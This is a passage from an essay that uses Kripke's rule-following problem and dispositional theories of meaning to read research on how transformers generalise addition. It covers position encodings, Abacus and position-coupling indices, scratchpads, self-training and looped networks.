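The philosopher Jared Warren published a detailed defence of the dispositional theory in 2020. Guardo (2021), in *Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster*, explains how the theory handles numbers that are too long to add. A person is directly disposed to give the answers to some small sums. She may have no direct disposition to answer 1,091 + 2,906, but she is disposed to work through the columns and arrive at 3,997. With much longer numbers she would die before she finished, but she is still disposed to carry out each step when she comes to it. Someone who adds too slowly to reach the fourteenth column in her lifetime can still add the 1 and the 3 in it. Warren calls the series of linked dispositions a composite disposition to give the sum. She doesn't need a larger brain to have it, because she already has every disposition in the series.

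Warren's account distinguishes between networks that perform alike on a test. A network with a separate table for each column has no disposition to add the digits of a column that was missing from its training, so it has no composite disposition to give the sum of longer numbers. A network that uses the same table for every column, and fails only to find the right digits, has at least part of what Warren requires.

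The composite disposition also depends on the links between the steps, and length failures show that these links can fail. A network may perform the column step reliably in each of the first 20 columns and then fail to move on to the next. A person who adds in columns has practised moving from one column to the next, and moving to the fourteenth column is no different from moving to the earlier ones. Experiments are needed to find out whether the same is true of a particular network.

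Warren deals with mistakes by counting only dispositions that meet three conditions. The situation must be normal, meaning that nothing inside or outside the person interferes with her thinking. The disposition must be general, meaning that she gives the answer in the overwhelming majority of such situations. It must also be stable, meaning that the share of other answers approaches zero as she makes more independent attempts at the sum. A person who is drunk or overlooks a carry may answer wrongly, but she still means addition if her general and stable answers in normal situations are the sums.

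Warren devised these conditions for speakers, and they have odd results for a network. If the network always outputs its most probable token, it gives the same answer every time it gets the same question. Xu and colleagues' network is therefore stable when it answers 1,054, and the condition that separates a person's slips from her settled answers cannot do so here. If a researcher instead sampled tokens according to their probabilities, answers that varied between attempts could count as slips.

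Normality is harder to apply to a network. Berg (2025), in *Problems for 'standard' dispositionalist accounts of semantic content*, reports that Warren ties it to the situations in which a speaker's cognitive mechanisms evolved and developed. For a network, the closest equivalent is training. If only sums like those in training are normal, the wrong answers to longer sums do not count. But this also excludes every sum on which addition and truncated addition differ, so nothing in Xu and colleagues' network favours addition. If instead a long sum is normal whenever the hardware works properly, the network's rule is truncated addition, and all its answers are correct.

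### Why some dispositions count and others do not

Suppose Warren has found conditions under which everyone who means addition is disposed to give the sum. Guardo asks why dispositions under these conditions should determine meaning. A person may now have both a disposition to answer 125 when sober and a disposition to answer 5 when drugged. Guardo calls this the privilege argument. Even if the theory gives the right result about "+", its defender must still explain why one set of dispositions, rather than another, determines meaning.

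One proposal is that the favoured dispositions are the ones that produce the right answers. This is circular, since 125 is the right answer to "68 + 57" only if "+" means addition, and that is what the dispositions were supposed to explain.

Another answer appeals to ideal conditions, but Guardo argues that it is hard to find conditions under which a person would give the sum and her answer would still reveal something about her as she is. A diamond cup would break easily if someone first gave it the structure of ordinary glass, but this does not make the cup fragile. Likewise, we would learn little about a person now from what she would answer with a vastly larger brain. If the ideal conditions only give her a longer life and an endless supply of paper, she keeps her present brain, but also any incorrigible tendency to make mistakes. Choosing the ideal conditions because they lead to addition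 would again be circular.

The remaining answer appeals to standard conditions, the ones in which people usually speak. Guardo considers this the most promising of the three but rejects it too, because in those conditions people have no direct disposition to give the sums of enormous numbers and are disposed to get some very long sums wrong.

Berg accepts the privilege argument and adds objections to Warren's conditions. One uses a new relative of quus called temporal quadding. A temporal quadder quadds on every prime-numbered attempt and adds on all others. The share of primes falls towards zero as numbers grow, from about 17% of the first 1,000 numbers to about 8% of the first million. If a person always gives the sum, the share of her answers that conflict with temporal quadding also approaches zero, so Warren's stability condition does not exclude it. Berg takes the idea from a more general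 argument by Guardo (2023).

A network with fixed weights that starts afresh on each sum has no record of how many attempts it has made, so it cannot compute temporal quaddition. The sceptic can still say that temporal quaddition is the rule and that the network breaks it on prime-numbered attempts. Here too, it is easier to establish what a system computes than what would make its answers correct.

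Berg mainly objects that Warren tries to exclude mistakes when he needs to explain what makes them mistakes. Warren says that a person who forgets to carry in the seventeenth step of a sum has made a mistake because she has a general and stable disposition to carry there in normal situations. But he admits that some errors may occur in normal situations too. Berg asks what standard those errors violate if dispositions in normal situations settle what she means.

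Berg gives the example of a person who consistently calls both elms and beeches "elms". Warren's theory implies that by "elm" she means "elm or beech", so she makes no mistake. Yet she may know that elms and beeches are different trees and believe that the word applies to only one of them. Truncated addition departs from the usual standard just as consistently. But a person can defer to other speakers, while a small network trained only on sums has no behaviour apart from its answers. If Berg is right that consistent misuse requires an outside standard, the obvious candidate for the network is the researchers' intention to teach addition.

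Some philosophers conclude that meaning addition by "plus" is a basic state that nothing else can explain. Reinikainen argues from remarks in the book that Kripke leaned towards this answer. On this view, there is a fact about which rule a person follows, but it offers no way to tell whether a network is in such a state.

### One network, two position encodings

When addition of long numbers succeeds with one position encoding and fails with another, researchers have usually trained two networks, each with its own weights. Warren could then assign a different function to each. The retrained network's success would not show that the original had a hidden disposition to add, just as breaking a diamond cup after changing its structure would not show that the cup had been fragile.

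The case is harder if the weights stay the same and only the position information changes at test time. Shintani's network comes close to this, since it could add most two-digit numbers in the usual layout but not with an extra zero in front. It had both dispositions at once, like Guardo's person who answers differently when drugged.

Warren would have to say which layout is normal. Training would give a non-circular reason to choose the usual one. Guardo would still ask why the conditions of training should decide which answers are correct. Berg would add that classing the answers in the other layout as abnormal is not enough to make them errors. Kripke's sceptic could accept every measurement in both layouts and still ask his original question.

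A researcher who calls the wrong answers errors in aligning digits has already adopted addition as the standard. That is legitimate, since the network is meant to add. Given that standard, researchers can investigate whether a better encoding lets the network use a rule it has already learned or supplies part of the rule.

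## Whether position encodings reveal the addition rule or supply it

Two networks can have the same architecture and train on the same short sums, yet one fails on longer sums while the other adds them almost perfectly because their position encodings differ. Perhaps short sums are enough to teach the addition rule, and a poor encoding merely keeps a network from applying it to longer numbers. This would support the view that the failing network can add but loses track of digits. Or perhaps short sums teach only part of the rule, and the designer of the better encoding put in the rest. That is closer to the view that the failing network has only matched patterns in short sums.

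Almost all the experiments train a new network with the new encoding, so they can show only how much of the rule a network learns from short sums when its designer supplies better position information.

### A longer sum under ordinary encodings

Suppose a network trains on numbers of up to 20 digits. The two numbers being added are padded with zeros where necessary so that they have the same number of digits, and all three numbers, including the answer, are written units first. A whole sum then takes 63 tokens for 20-digit numbers and 66 for 21-digit numbers.

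A learned absolute encoding adds a separate vector to the token in each place. Training never adjusts the vectors for places 64 to 66, so they still have their random starting values when a 21-digit sum uses them. The plus sign also moves to place 22, where it never appeared in training. The small transformer in *Rational Transductors* (2026) had learned vectors for 5,000 places, trained on numbers of 10 to 40 digits, and scored 0% at 100 digits. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of passing carries over long distances, but the untrained vectors are a simpler explanation, since they could cause errors even in a sum without carries.

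A relative encoding uses the distances between tokens, so it cannot run out of numbered positions, but the distances needed for addition grow with the length of the numbers. When the network adds two n-digit numbers and is about to write a digit of the answer, the matching digits are n tokens back in the second number and 2n + 1 tokens back in the first. These distances are the same for every column of a sum. They are at most 20 and 41 in training, but 21 and 43 in a 21-digit sum. The network therefore has to work out the right distances from the length of the numbers.

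*A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) states when a single attention head with a relative encoding will keep picking the right token in longer strings. The main condition is that the required distance settles on a single value for almost all tokens. Looking at the previous token meets this condition because the distance is always 1, but matching columns in the layout above does not.

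A network can also work without any position encoding. It still has some information about order, because each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, prove that such a network can recover each token's position. For example, if the first token carries the value 1, all others carry 0, and each token takes the plain average of the values up to and including its own, the result at position t is 1/t, which later parts of the network can turn back into t. However, 1/60 and 1/61 differ by less than 0.0003, so neighbouring positions in a long sum are hard to tell apart.

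A one-layer network cannot use this method. In *Position Coupling*, Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024) prove that a one-layer network without a position encoding predicts the same next token for any two strings that contain the same tokens in a different order and end with the same token. It must therefore start its answers to 12 + 34 and 13 + 24 with the same digit, although the sums are 46 and 37. Its exact-match accuracy cannot exceed 6.2% on three-digit sums and 0.13% on five-digit sums.

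### The case for no encoding at all

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared networks without a position encoding to networks with four common encodings. One was an absolute encoding that computes a vector for any place from sine and cosine waves. The other three depend on distance:

- T5's relative encoding learns an adjustment for each distance and treats all distances beyond a threshold alike.
- ALiBi reduces attention to a token in proportion to its distance.
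- Rotary encoding rotates the network's internal vectors by an angle that grows with the place, so that comparisons between two tokens depend on how far apart they are.

The researchers trained networks of about 107 million weights on ten tasks, including addition, copying and sorting, with three training runs for each combination of task and encoding. For most tasks, the training lengths went up to 20 and the test lengths up to 40. Nearly all the networks did well at the training lengths. On longer inputs, the networks without a position encoding ranked best overall, followed by those with T5's encoding. ALiBi ranked in the middle, and the absolute and rotary encodings did poorly.

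This result seemed to favour the first reading, because if a network does better when its designer supplies less, the designer can hardly be supplying the rule. But *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) calls the ability to handle longer inputs that Kazemnejad and colleagues found "extremely weak" and only slightly better than with explicit encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) attributes the poor performance of absolute encoding to the experimental set-up, in which later positions never occurred during training. It finds absolute encoding more powerful than no encoding when those positions do occur in training.

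Networks can have trouble with unfamiliar distances between positions as well as with unfamiliar positions. In Nevermann and Gros's copying experiments, where every position had occurred in training and only the distances were new, networks without a position encoding still did best and those with rotary encoding did worst.

### One index for each column

The encodings above number the tokens or measure the distances between them without regard to what the tokens are. A place-value encoding gives digits of the same column the same index. Cho and colleagues call their version position coupling and illustrate it with 653 + 49 = 702. They pad the second number and the answer with zeros and reverse the answer, so the string is 653+049=2070. If the starting index is 6, the digits receive these indices:

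| Column | Digits in the first number, second number and answer | Their places in the string | Shared index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3, 9, 2 | 3, 7, 9 | 8 |
| Tens | 5, 4, 0 | 2, 6, 10 | 7 |
| Hundreds | 6, 0, 7 | 1, 5, 11 | 6 |
| Thousands | none, none, 0 | 12 | 5 |

The plus and equals signs both receive index 9. To write the 7 in the hundreds column, the network needs the two operand digits with index 6, and it can work out the carry from the three digits with index 7. These relations hold for numbers of any length, whereas adding one digit to each number would move the units from places 3, 7 and 9 in the string to places 4, 9 and 11.

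Abacus embeddings, which McLeish and colleagues developed at about the same time, work in much the same way. Every number starts with its units digit, and the index counts from the start of each number. The sum above becomes 356 + 94 = 207. The digits 3, 9 and 2 share the first index; 5, 4 and 0 share the second; and 6 and 7 share the third. Tokens that are not digits get index 0, and the numbers need no padding.

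If the count always started at 1, a network trained on 20-digit numbers would never see index 21 in an operand. Both methods therefore start the count at a random index during training. McLeish and colleagues usually drew the starting index from 1 to 100, so a three-digit number might have the indices 41, 42 and 43 in one training batch and 90, 91 and 92 in another. During testing, the count starts at 1.

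The random start moves the boundary but does not remove it. If the start is at most k and the training numbers have at most n digits, then

largest trained index for an operand = k + n − 1

With k = 101 and n = 20, this is 120, the greatest number of digits to which McLeish and colleagues report that these networks generalized. When they changed k, the range of lengths that the networks could add also changed. Yet k is a setting that the designer chooses, and it has nothing to do with arithmetic.

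Accuracy can also drop just below the limit, because the last few indices rarely occur in training. Index 120 occurs in an operand only if the start is 101 and the number has all 20 digits. If all lengths are equally common, a middle index such as 60 occurs 210 times as often. McLeish and colleagues saw this effect in networks trained on 40-digit numbers with starts of up to 175. Those networks were less accurate with the largest indices, such as 214. The researchers expect longer training to fix this.

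### Scores on longer sums

Before these methods appeared, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, obtained the best results by adding column information to the text as index hints, the letters that mark digits of the same column. They combined the hints with FIRE, a relative encoding that scales each distance by the current position in the string. They also used randomized position numbers, which keep the tokens in order but skip ahead at random, so that large position numbers occur even in short training strings.

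| Experiment | Longest training numbers | Test numbers | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, index hints and FIRE | 40 digits | 100 digits | over 98% in the best of 10 networks |
| McLeish and colleagues, Abacus embeddings | 20 digits | up to 120 digits | at least 95% in five networks |
| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 10 digits | up to 70 digits | median over 95% in 8 runs |
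| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 20 digits | up to 135 digits | median over 95% in 8 runs |
| Cho and colleagues, position coupling | 30 digits | up to 200 digits | median over 95% in 8 runs |

The five networks in the table that use Abacus embeddings pass each sum through the same layers twice. Networks that used their layers only once averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. Cho and colleagues' networks needed only one layer and had indices for sums of up to 200 digits. In a separate experiment, training on numbers of up to 160 digits extended the range to 500 digits.

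Place-value encodings use a random start, which trains every index. Cho and colleagues gave an ordinary absolute encoding a random start too, and those networks still failed on longer sums, as did networks without an encoding. The random start alone therefore does not explain why place-value encodings succeed, and the shared index also matters. In the same comparison, networks with index hints were trained on numbers of up to 30 digits. They did not generalize past 50 digits and failed completely at 70 digits and above.

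The errors also suggest that matching digits is the main obstacle. Networks that Zhou and colleagues trained without hints on ten-digit numbers often added neighbouring digits instead of the right ones in 11-digit sums. Writing the two digits of each column side by side did not help, because the networks then put the results in neighbouring places in the answer. With hints, errors were about equally common in sums with and without carries.

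*Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) describes a method that assigns random fractional positions instead of whole ones. One sum printed in the paper is 50 + 60,187,731,105, which has no carries, so the first nine digits of the answer only have to be copied from the second number. A network with ordinary positions got three of those nine digits wrong. With random fractional positions it got one wrong, so the answer was still incorrect.

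### Abacus indices in a language model

The networks above were trained from scratch on arithmetic only. Barman and colleagues added an Abacus-style encoding to Qwen3-0.6B, an existing language model, and trained it on numbers of up to 20 digits. Exact-match accuracy within the training range rose from 76.12% to 91.80%. It rose from zero to 72.85% on numbers one or two digits longer, and from zero to 34.20% on numbers three or four digits longer.

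Within the training range, the Abacus version was less accurate than the auxiliary format from the same experiments. It was about as accurate in the near band and more than three times as accurate in the far band. A model that scores higher on short sums therefore won't necessarily do better on long ones.

Accuracy still fell much faster than occasional slips would explain. If the model had made independent slips at the rate implied by its score within the training range, it would have scored about 84% in the near band and 82% in the far band. The gap may be partly due to the number of training sums, since Barman and colleagues normally used 50,000 and McLeish and colleagues used 20 million, and partly due to the language model's earlier training on text. The test therefore shows that column indices help such a model a great deal, but not how much they could help at best.

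Barman and colleagues think the result supports their view that the model has no rule for addition. They point out that the encoding contains no way to compute a carry and no procedure for working through the columns. It only biases how the model extends its training examples, and, they write, "that bias is doing most of the work". But as the argument about quus shows, every learner needs some bias to extend a finite set of examples, so a model's dependence on one does not establish that it lacks a rule.

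### What the indices leave to be learned

The same indices work for operations other than addition. McLeish and colleagues trained small networks on an even mix of addition and subtraction, and the networks extended both to much longer numbers. The indices don't encode that 8 and 7 make 15, that the 1 goes to the next column, or that subtraction borrows where addition carries, so the networks must have learned all this from the short training problems.

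Cho and colleagues trained a one-layer network with two attention heads on numbers of up to five digits, then averaged its attention over 10,000 six-digit sums. One head attended to the two operand digits of the column the network was about to write, and the other to the three digits of the previous column. Lee and colleagues showed that a network can recover the carry from those three digits.

Nobody programmed this division of labour. It closely resembles a network that Cho and colleagues constructed by hand to prove that one layer with two heads can add numbers of up to

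2^⌊(d − 17)/2⌋ − 2 digits

where d is the number of values that represent each token, and the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 57, the limit is over a million digits. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the attention patterns suggest that training can find something similar.

These findings favour the first reading for carrying, and so does the effect of training length. With the same hints and FIRE, Zhou and colleagues' networks did not generalize to longer sums at all after training on up to ten digits. They generalized to 25 digits after training on up to 20, to 45 after training on up to 30, and to 100 after training on up to 40. If the position information had supplied the whole rule, training on up to ten digits should have been enough, since sums of that length already contain every case of the column step.

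The position indices nevertheless contain part of the school method, which begins by writing units under units. A child who adds on squared paper with the digits already in place still has to know the digit sums and carry correctly. But if she adds correctly only on paper prepared this way, she has not learned the whole method. Cho and colleagues say they aim to "inject the known structure of a task" into a transformer, which accurately describes what position coupling does.

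A further experiment by McLeish and colleagues shows how specific this help is. Networks learned to sort lists of up to ten numbers, each with up to ten digits. When the numbers grew to 30 digits, Abacus embeddings scored 68.63% and FIRE scored 55.32%. When the lists grew to 30 numbers instead, Abacus embeddings scored 9.67% and FIRE scored 21.35%. Abacus embeddings mark a digit's place within its number but not a number's place within the list, and they helped only when the numbers got longer.

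The other experiment involved no arithmetic. The network received two binary strings, one containing a single 1, and had to output a string as long as the longer one, with the 1 in the same column. For 001 and 00000 the answer is 00100. Networks with Abacus embeddings worked at greater lengths than those with FIRE or no encoding, which confirms that the latter have trouble with alignment itself. Accuracy was still lower than in addition, although the task looks easier. Most wrong answers had one zero too many or too few. McLeish and colleagues suggest that networks have difficulty producing the same token many times in a row, a problem that column indices evidently do not solve.

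### Practice in every column

Besides alignment, the random start supplies practice at columns beyond the length of the training numbers. Networks in Xu and colleagues' experiments lacked this practice and ignored the columns that held only zeros in training. With Abacus embeddings, 20-digit training numbers and starts of up to 100, every index up to 119 holds varied digits at some time during training. The network has therefore practised every column in a 100-digit sum, though never so many columns in one sum.

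A network could therefore add 100-digit numbers without applying the same column step at every index. It might have a separate, complete table for each of the 119 indices, and a network with one shared table would score just as well. Failure beyond the largest trained index does not distinguish the two, since a network with a shared table would also receive an untrained vector there and might not find the right digits. Researchers could distinguish them by leaving one combination, such as 8 + 7, out of the training data whenever it would fall at index 60. A network with a shared table would still give the right digit there, but in a network with separate tables, the table for index 60 would have no entry for 8 + 7.

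But practice in every column is not enough. Cho and colleagues' networks trained on ten-digit numbers had practised every index needed for 200-digit sums, yet they were reliable only up to 70 digits, which untrained indices and missing tables cannot explain. One possible cause is that attention takes a weighted average over all the tokens, so small weights on irrelevant digits add up as the string grows.

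High scores on random sums also don't show whether the network computes addition or addition with limited carries, the function that Xu and colleagues predict for both relative encodings and Abacus embeddings. If a network trained on 20-digit numbers could pass a carry through only about 20 columns, it would get a random 100-digit sum wrong about four times in a billion billion, so random tests would almost certainly not expose the limit. The attention pattern in Cho and colleagues' network is better evidence that it computes addition, because a network that computes each carry from the previous column's input and answer digits has no such limit. Tests on sums chosen for their long carry chains would be even better evidence.

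### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Zhou and colleagues trained ten networks with FIRE that differed only in their starting weights. All ten fitted the training data almost perfectly and scored 100% on sums within the training range. On longer sums their accuracy varied widely, from near-perfect addition of 100-digit numbers to 0% at 90 digits, as McLeish and colleagues summarize the results.

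Zhou and colleagues then combined three sets of starting weights with five orders of the same training data. The order alone made a large difference, although some starting weights gave good results with almost any order. Even a single network's accuracy on long sums rose and fell during training while its accuracy on short sums stayed the same. Larger networks and standard methods of preventing overfitting did not remove the variation.

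The ten networks trained on the same short sums with the same encoding, but not all of them learned to add long numbers. Neither reading explains this in its simple form. If the sums had taught the rule and the encoding had only revealed it, all ten should have succeeded. The same is true if the encoding had supplied whatever the sums left out. Together, the examples and the encoding made addition a likely result of training, but not the only possible one.

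The ten networks are also a closer parallel to Kripke's example than networks with different encodings are, because they had the same design and the same record of correct sums but still continued differently. Sorting provides a similar case without any position encoding. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) studied small transformers trained mostly on lists of 16 numbers. As the title indicates, they learn two competing methods, and only one also works at other lengths.

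The errors of the more successful networks look like slips. Excluding two networks with almost no correct answers, over 90% of the wrong answers to 100-digit sums had just one wrong digit, and the errors were spread fairly evenly over the columns. A network that gets 98% of such sums right makes a mistake in about one column in 5,000. We can reasonably call this addition with occasional errors, but that description does not fit a network that trained on the same data and gets every 90-digit sum wrong.

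Place-value encodings make the outcome more consistent. All five of McLeish and colleagues' networks scored at least 95% at every length up to 120 digits. Written-out steps also reduce the variation between seeds but do not eliminate it, according to *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024). This consistency is some evidence that the encodings supply the rule, because the more of the rule a designer builds in, the less the result depends on chance. Cho and colleagues found that six-layer networks generalized slightly worse than networks with one to five layers. They suspect that a larger network has more ways to fit short sums without learning the general method.

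Some published scores also depend on choices researchers made after seeing results on long sums. Zhou and colleagues report the best of ten networks. Cho and colleagues report medians, but within each run they kept the version of the network that did best on 200-digit validation sums. Neither group trained on long sums, but both used results on them to choose among networks that were equally good at short addition.

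## Whether written-out steps and loops produce a rule without a length limit

A position encoding can show a network which digits belong together. The school method also requires a step for each column and a rule to repeat it until no digits remain. Some researchers have tried to supply these parts more directly by training a network to write out every step before it gives the answer. Others make a network apply the same layers repeatedly, with more passes for longer numbers.

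A network that writes out its steps seems closer to following a rule than one that goes straight from the question to the answer. But it also learns from a finite number of short examples. If a list of sums fits both addition and a quus-like function, so does a list of sums with the working shown.

### Addition on a scratchpad

A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps that a model writes out before its final answer. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, trained language models to write one for addition. Their example is 29 + 57, where C stands for the carry:

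| What the model writes | What the line records |
|---|---|
| 29 + 57, C: 0 | The sum, with no carry yet |
| 2 + 5, 6 C: 1 | 9 + 7 = 16, so write 6 and carry 1 |
| , 86 C: 0 | 2 + 5 + 1 = 8, so write 8 and carry 0 |
| 086 | The last carry, 0, goes in front |
| 86 | The answer |

Each line contains everything the model needs to write the next one. The model runs through all its layers again for every token it writes, so a longer sum gets more computation. Because the model writes a definite digit at each step, small inaccuracies in its internal values do not build up from one step to the next.

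Nye and colleagues trained models of 2 million to 1 billion weights on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 8 digits, and tested them on 9 and 10 digits. Without a scratchpad for writing out the steps, even the largest model failed completely on the longer sums. With one, accuracy on the longer sums rose steadily with model size. The researchers then trained models that had learned to use the scratchpad to give the answer directly. This worked no better than training on bare answers from the start, so practising the steps apparently didn't help unless the models also wrote them out when answering.

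A year later, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) reported in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* that scratchpads did not solve the problem. They tested parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The scratchpad records the answer so far after each digit, so for 1101 it reads 1, 0, 0, 1. Each step combines the next digit with the previous answer, so there are only four cases. Models trained on strings of up to about 20 digits still did badly on longer ones.

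When the string was too long, the models got even the first few steps wrong, although they got the same steps right in short strings, so the errors did not come from slips accumulating over more steps. Anil and colleagues concluded that attention was not finding the relevant digit. They then padded the strings so that the total length and the distance to the relevant digit stayed within the trained range. This helped, but considerable failures remained, which they attributed mainly to the irrelevant digits around the relevant one in a long string.

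### Copying with small changes

Later scratchpads made the next digit easier to find. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* models its steps on a Turing machine, an abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time on a long tape. Each step copies the previous one with a small change. For 4324 + 139, the network first writes 432e+13j(1,3). The letters a to j stand for the digits 0 to 9 and mark the column being added. Here e is 4 and j is 9, which add to 13, so the brackets hold a carry of 1 and an answer digit of 3. The next step is 43c+1d(0,63), because 2 + 3 plus the carried 1 is 6. Two more steps lead to 4463.

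The network's position encoding suited copying. Some attention heads could attend only to the few most recent tokens, and the rest could attend to the whole text but had no position information. Together, the heads can find the current place in the previous step by matching the last few characters written. After training on numbers of up to 50 digits, the network got 98% of 100-digit sums right.

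That score requires very reliable copying. A 100-digit sum takes about 16,000 tokens in this format. If a single wrong token spoils the answer and errors are independent, 98% accuracy means about one wrong token in 800,000. At the same rate, a 1000-digit sum would take 1.5 million tokens and be correct only about 15% of the time, even if the network could handle that many tokens. Such a decline would resemble a careful person's slips much more than the sudden collapses in other networks. The researchers warn that errors may accumulate. They also trained networks to carry out single steps of randomly chosen Turing machines. These networks worked almost perfectly on tapes two to three times as long as those in training, but the test did not show that they could carry out many steps in a row.

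Cho, Cha and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Transformers Can Length-Generalize in Both Operand Length and Count*, combined a scratchpad with a place-value encoding to add many numbers at once. For 57 + 48 + 96, the network writes the running totals 0, 57, 105 and 201, each with its units digit first. One set of indices marks each digit's column, and a second set marks which number comes next. The training sums had up to 10 numbers of up to 10 digits, and the test sums had up to 30 numbers of up to 30 digits. The largest test sums required 1,023 correct tokens in a row. A two-layer network reached a median accuracy of at least 90% for every combination of sizes, while the lowest median for the six-layer network was 67.8%.

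The same steps helped little when networks could not find the digits. Networks that used the same scratchpad with FIRE or no position encoding failed completely at adding 13 numbers of 13 digits each. Cho and colleagues also tested parity, using the scratchpad format that Anil and colleagues had tried. Networks with FIRE or no position encoding worked on strings of up to 35 digits, but those with shared indices had near-perfect accuracy up to 100.

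The layout of the steps can matter more than the length of the training numbers. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) tested two layouts of an inductive scratchpad, in which the network derives each state from the one before. Networks trained on numbers of up to 10 digits reached 18 or 20 digits with one layout. Networks trained on only up to 4 digits reached 26 with the other, and 30 for some starting weights. Both layouts had a fixed size of 30, set before training.

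A scratchpad also gives the network a lot of help. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* criticizes Turing programs because the training text shows the expert's internal state at every step, so the transformer only has to memorize an algorithm it has been given. This fairly describes the carry in the brackets. But schoolchildren are also given the algorithm, and people do not usually deny that they can add. The remaining question is how a network that has memorized the steps applies them to a longer number.

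### Training on its own answers

*Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a network trained on n-digit numbers can often add numbers with n + 1 digits. The network first trained on 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits, written units first. It then answered 50,000 sums of 17-digit numbers, and its answers became new training data without anyone correcting them. The next round did the same with 18 digits, and so on. The network, which had no position encoding, eventually added numbers of up to 100 digits almost perfectly.

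With numbers in the usual order, self-training failed after a few rounds. Many wrong answers were too short, usually because they lacked digits near the end, and training on them made the next round's answers worse. Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues call this an error avalanche. They prevented it by discarding answers that were much shorter than the longest in the same batch. After training on correct examples of up to 10 digits and 60 rounds of self-training, the model was over 98% accurate on numbers of up to 70 digits.

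By the end, these networks had trained on sums almost as long as the longest test sums, so they did not jump straight from 16 digits to 100. But from 17 digits on, nothing outside the network determined the right answer. If it had answered the 17-digit sums by truncated addition, the next round would have trained it in truncated addition. The success therefore depends on how the network happened to continue after the correct examples and on the researchers' decision to lengthen the numbers one digit at a time. The filter also uses a fact about addition, that longer numbers have longer sums.

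When the researchers retested 19-digit sums that a network had answered wrongly in an earlier round, accuracy on them fell with further training, because the network had memorized its wrong answers. It still went on to add longer numbers correctly. Strictly speaking, it had learned a quus-like function that agrees with addition almost everywhere but differs from it on a few scattered sums. Tests on random sums would almost never reveal this, because there are far more 19-digit sums than any network could have answered in training.

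### Repeating the same layers

An ordinary transformer passes its input through a fixed stack of layers. A looped transformer reuses the same layers and can make more passes for longer inputs. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (Fan, Du and colleagues, 2024) describes a program for binary addition that suits this design. In essence, each pass adds all the columns at once without carrying, and lists the carries separately, one column further left. The next pass adds those carries in the same way. For example, 011 + 001 (3 + 1) becomes 010 + 010, then 000 + 100, and then 100 + 000, which gives 100 (4). For n-digit numbers, n + 1 passes are enough.

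Fan and colleagues trained their networks only on sums, answers and the number of passes for each sum, without these intermediate results. A four-digit sum had to be right after five passes and a five-digit sum after six, so the same layers had to be useful at many different points in a calculation. This makes the network more likely to learn a repeatable step but does not guarantee it. At test time, the researchers either supplied the number of passes or stopped at the pass where the network was most confident of its output.

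*Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* shows how unreliable the outcome is. It uses networks that follow the design of Fan and colleagues and compares four ways of setting the number of passes in training, with 32 training runs for each. In the learned version, an extra part of the network assigns a probability to each number of passes, and training rewards it when the sampled number leads to a good answer. The table gives average exact match on binary numbers of 20 to 60 digits, all longer than the training numbers. The second column counts a sum as correct if the right answer appears after any number of passes, and the third counts only the answer at the pass where the method stops.

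| Passes in training | Right after some pass | Right at the chosen pass | Standard deviation between runs (any pass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 34.2% | 17.8% | 7.4 points |
| As many as there are digits | 22.1% | 14.3% | 9.9 points |
| Number of digits, varied by up to 5 | 30.9% | 29.6% | 5.9 points |
| Learned | 45.0% | 39.2% | 2.7 points |

In all four cases, the network repeats one set of layers, but most of its answers to longer sums are wrong. Even with learned stopping, average accuracy stayed above 90% only up to 30 digits, counting a sum as correct if the answer was right after any pass. Repeating layers is therefore not enough, because training must also produce a step that still works when it is repeated more often and on longer inputs.

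The networks trained with a fixed number of passes were also often right only within a narrow range of passes, and their answers kept changing if the passes continued. In the program described above, the answer no longer changes once there are no carries left, so a network that reaches the right answer and then changes it cannot be repeating that program. Varying the number of passes in training made the answers much steadier, but steady answers could still be wrong. When the task was to copy a string, learned stopping gave the most consistent results of the four methods but the lowest accuracy, 43.2% even when a correct answer on any pass counted.

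Other experiments have found limits on length and nesting. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026) reports perfect accuracy on addition at the training width, with the correct earlier digits supplied, but a decline beyond eight digits. At 32 digits, its eight-layer models averaged between 14.89% and 16.84%. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) trained standard looped transformers to evaluate expressions with one or two levels of brackets. The researchers supplied the right number of passes for deeper expressions, so the networks did not have to decide when to stop. Accuracy still fell towards chance at three levels.

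Ibrahimli, Wermter and Lee (2026) report a more encouraging result in *Adaptive Recurrence as Algorithmic Time for Length Generalization in Addition*. Their small looped transformers learned when to halt and added decimal numbers without position encodings or any other help in lining up the digits. The networks generalized beyond the training range under several kinds of training. Inside the networks, the researchers found that later positions in the answer settled in later passes, as one would expect if the network worked through the columns in order. This is better evidence of a repeated step than accuracy alone.

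*Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) distinguishes looped networks in which the number of passes depends on the length of the input from those in which researchers can set it separately. This matters for what the network has learned, because a researcher who counts the digits and sets the number of passes has performed part of the procedure.

### Agents that move from cell to cell

The networks that generalize furthest do not have to find a distant digit. *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* trains a small network that occupies one cell of a grid at a time. At each step it reads the symbol in its cell, writes a symbol there, and stays or moves to a neighbouring cell. The training data record everything an expert program reads, writes and does, but not the program's internal state. The researchers compare this to students who can see what a teacher writes on the board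 but not what the teacher is thinking.

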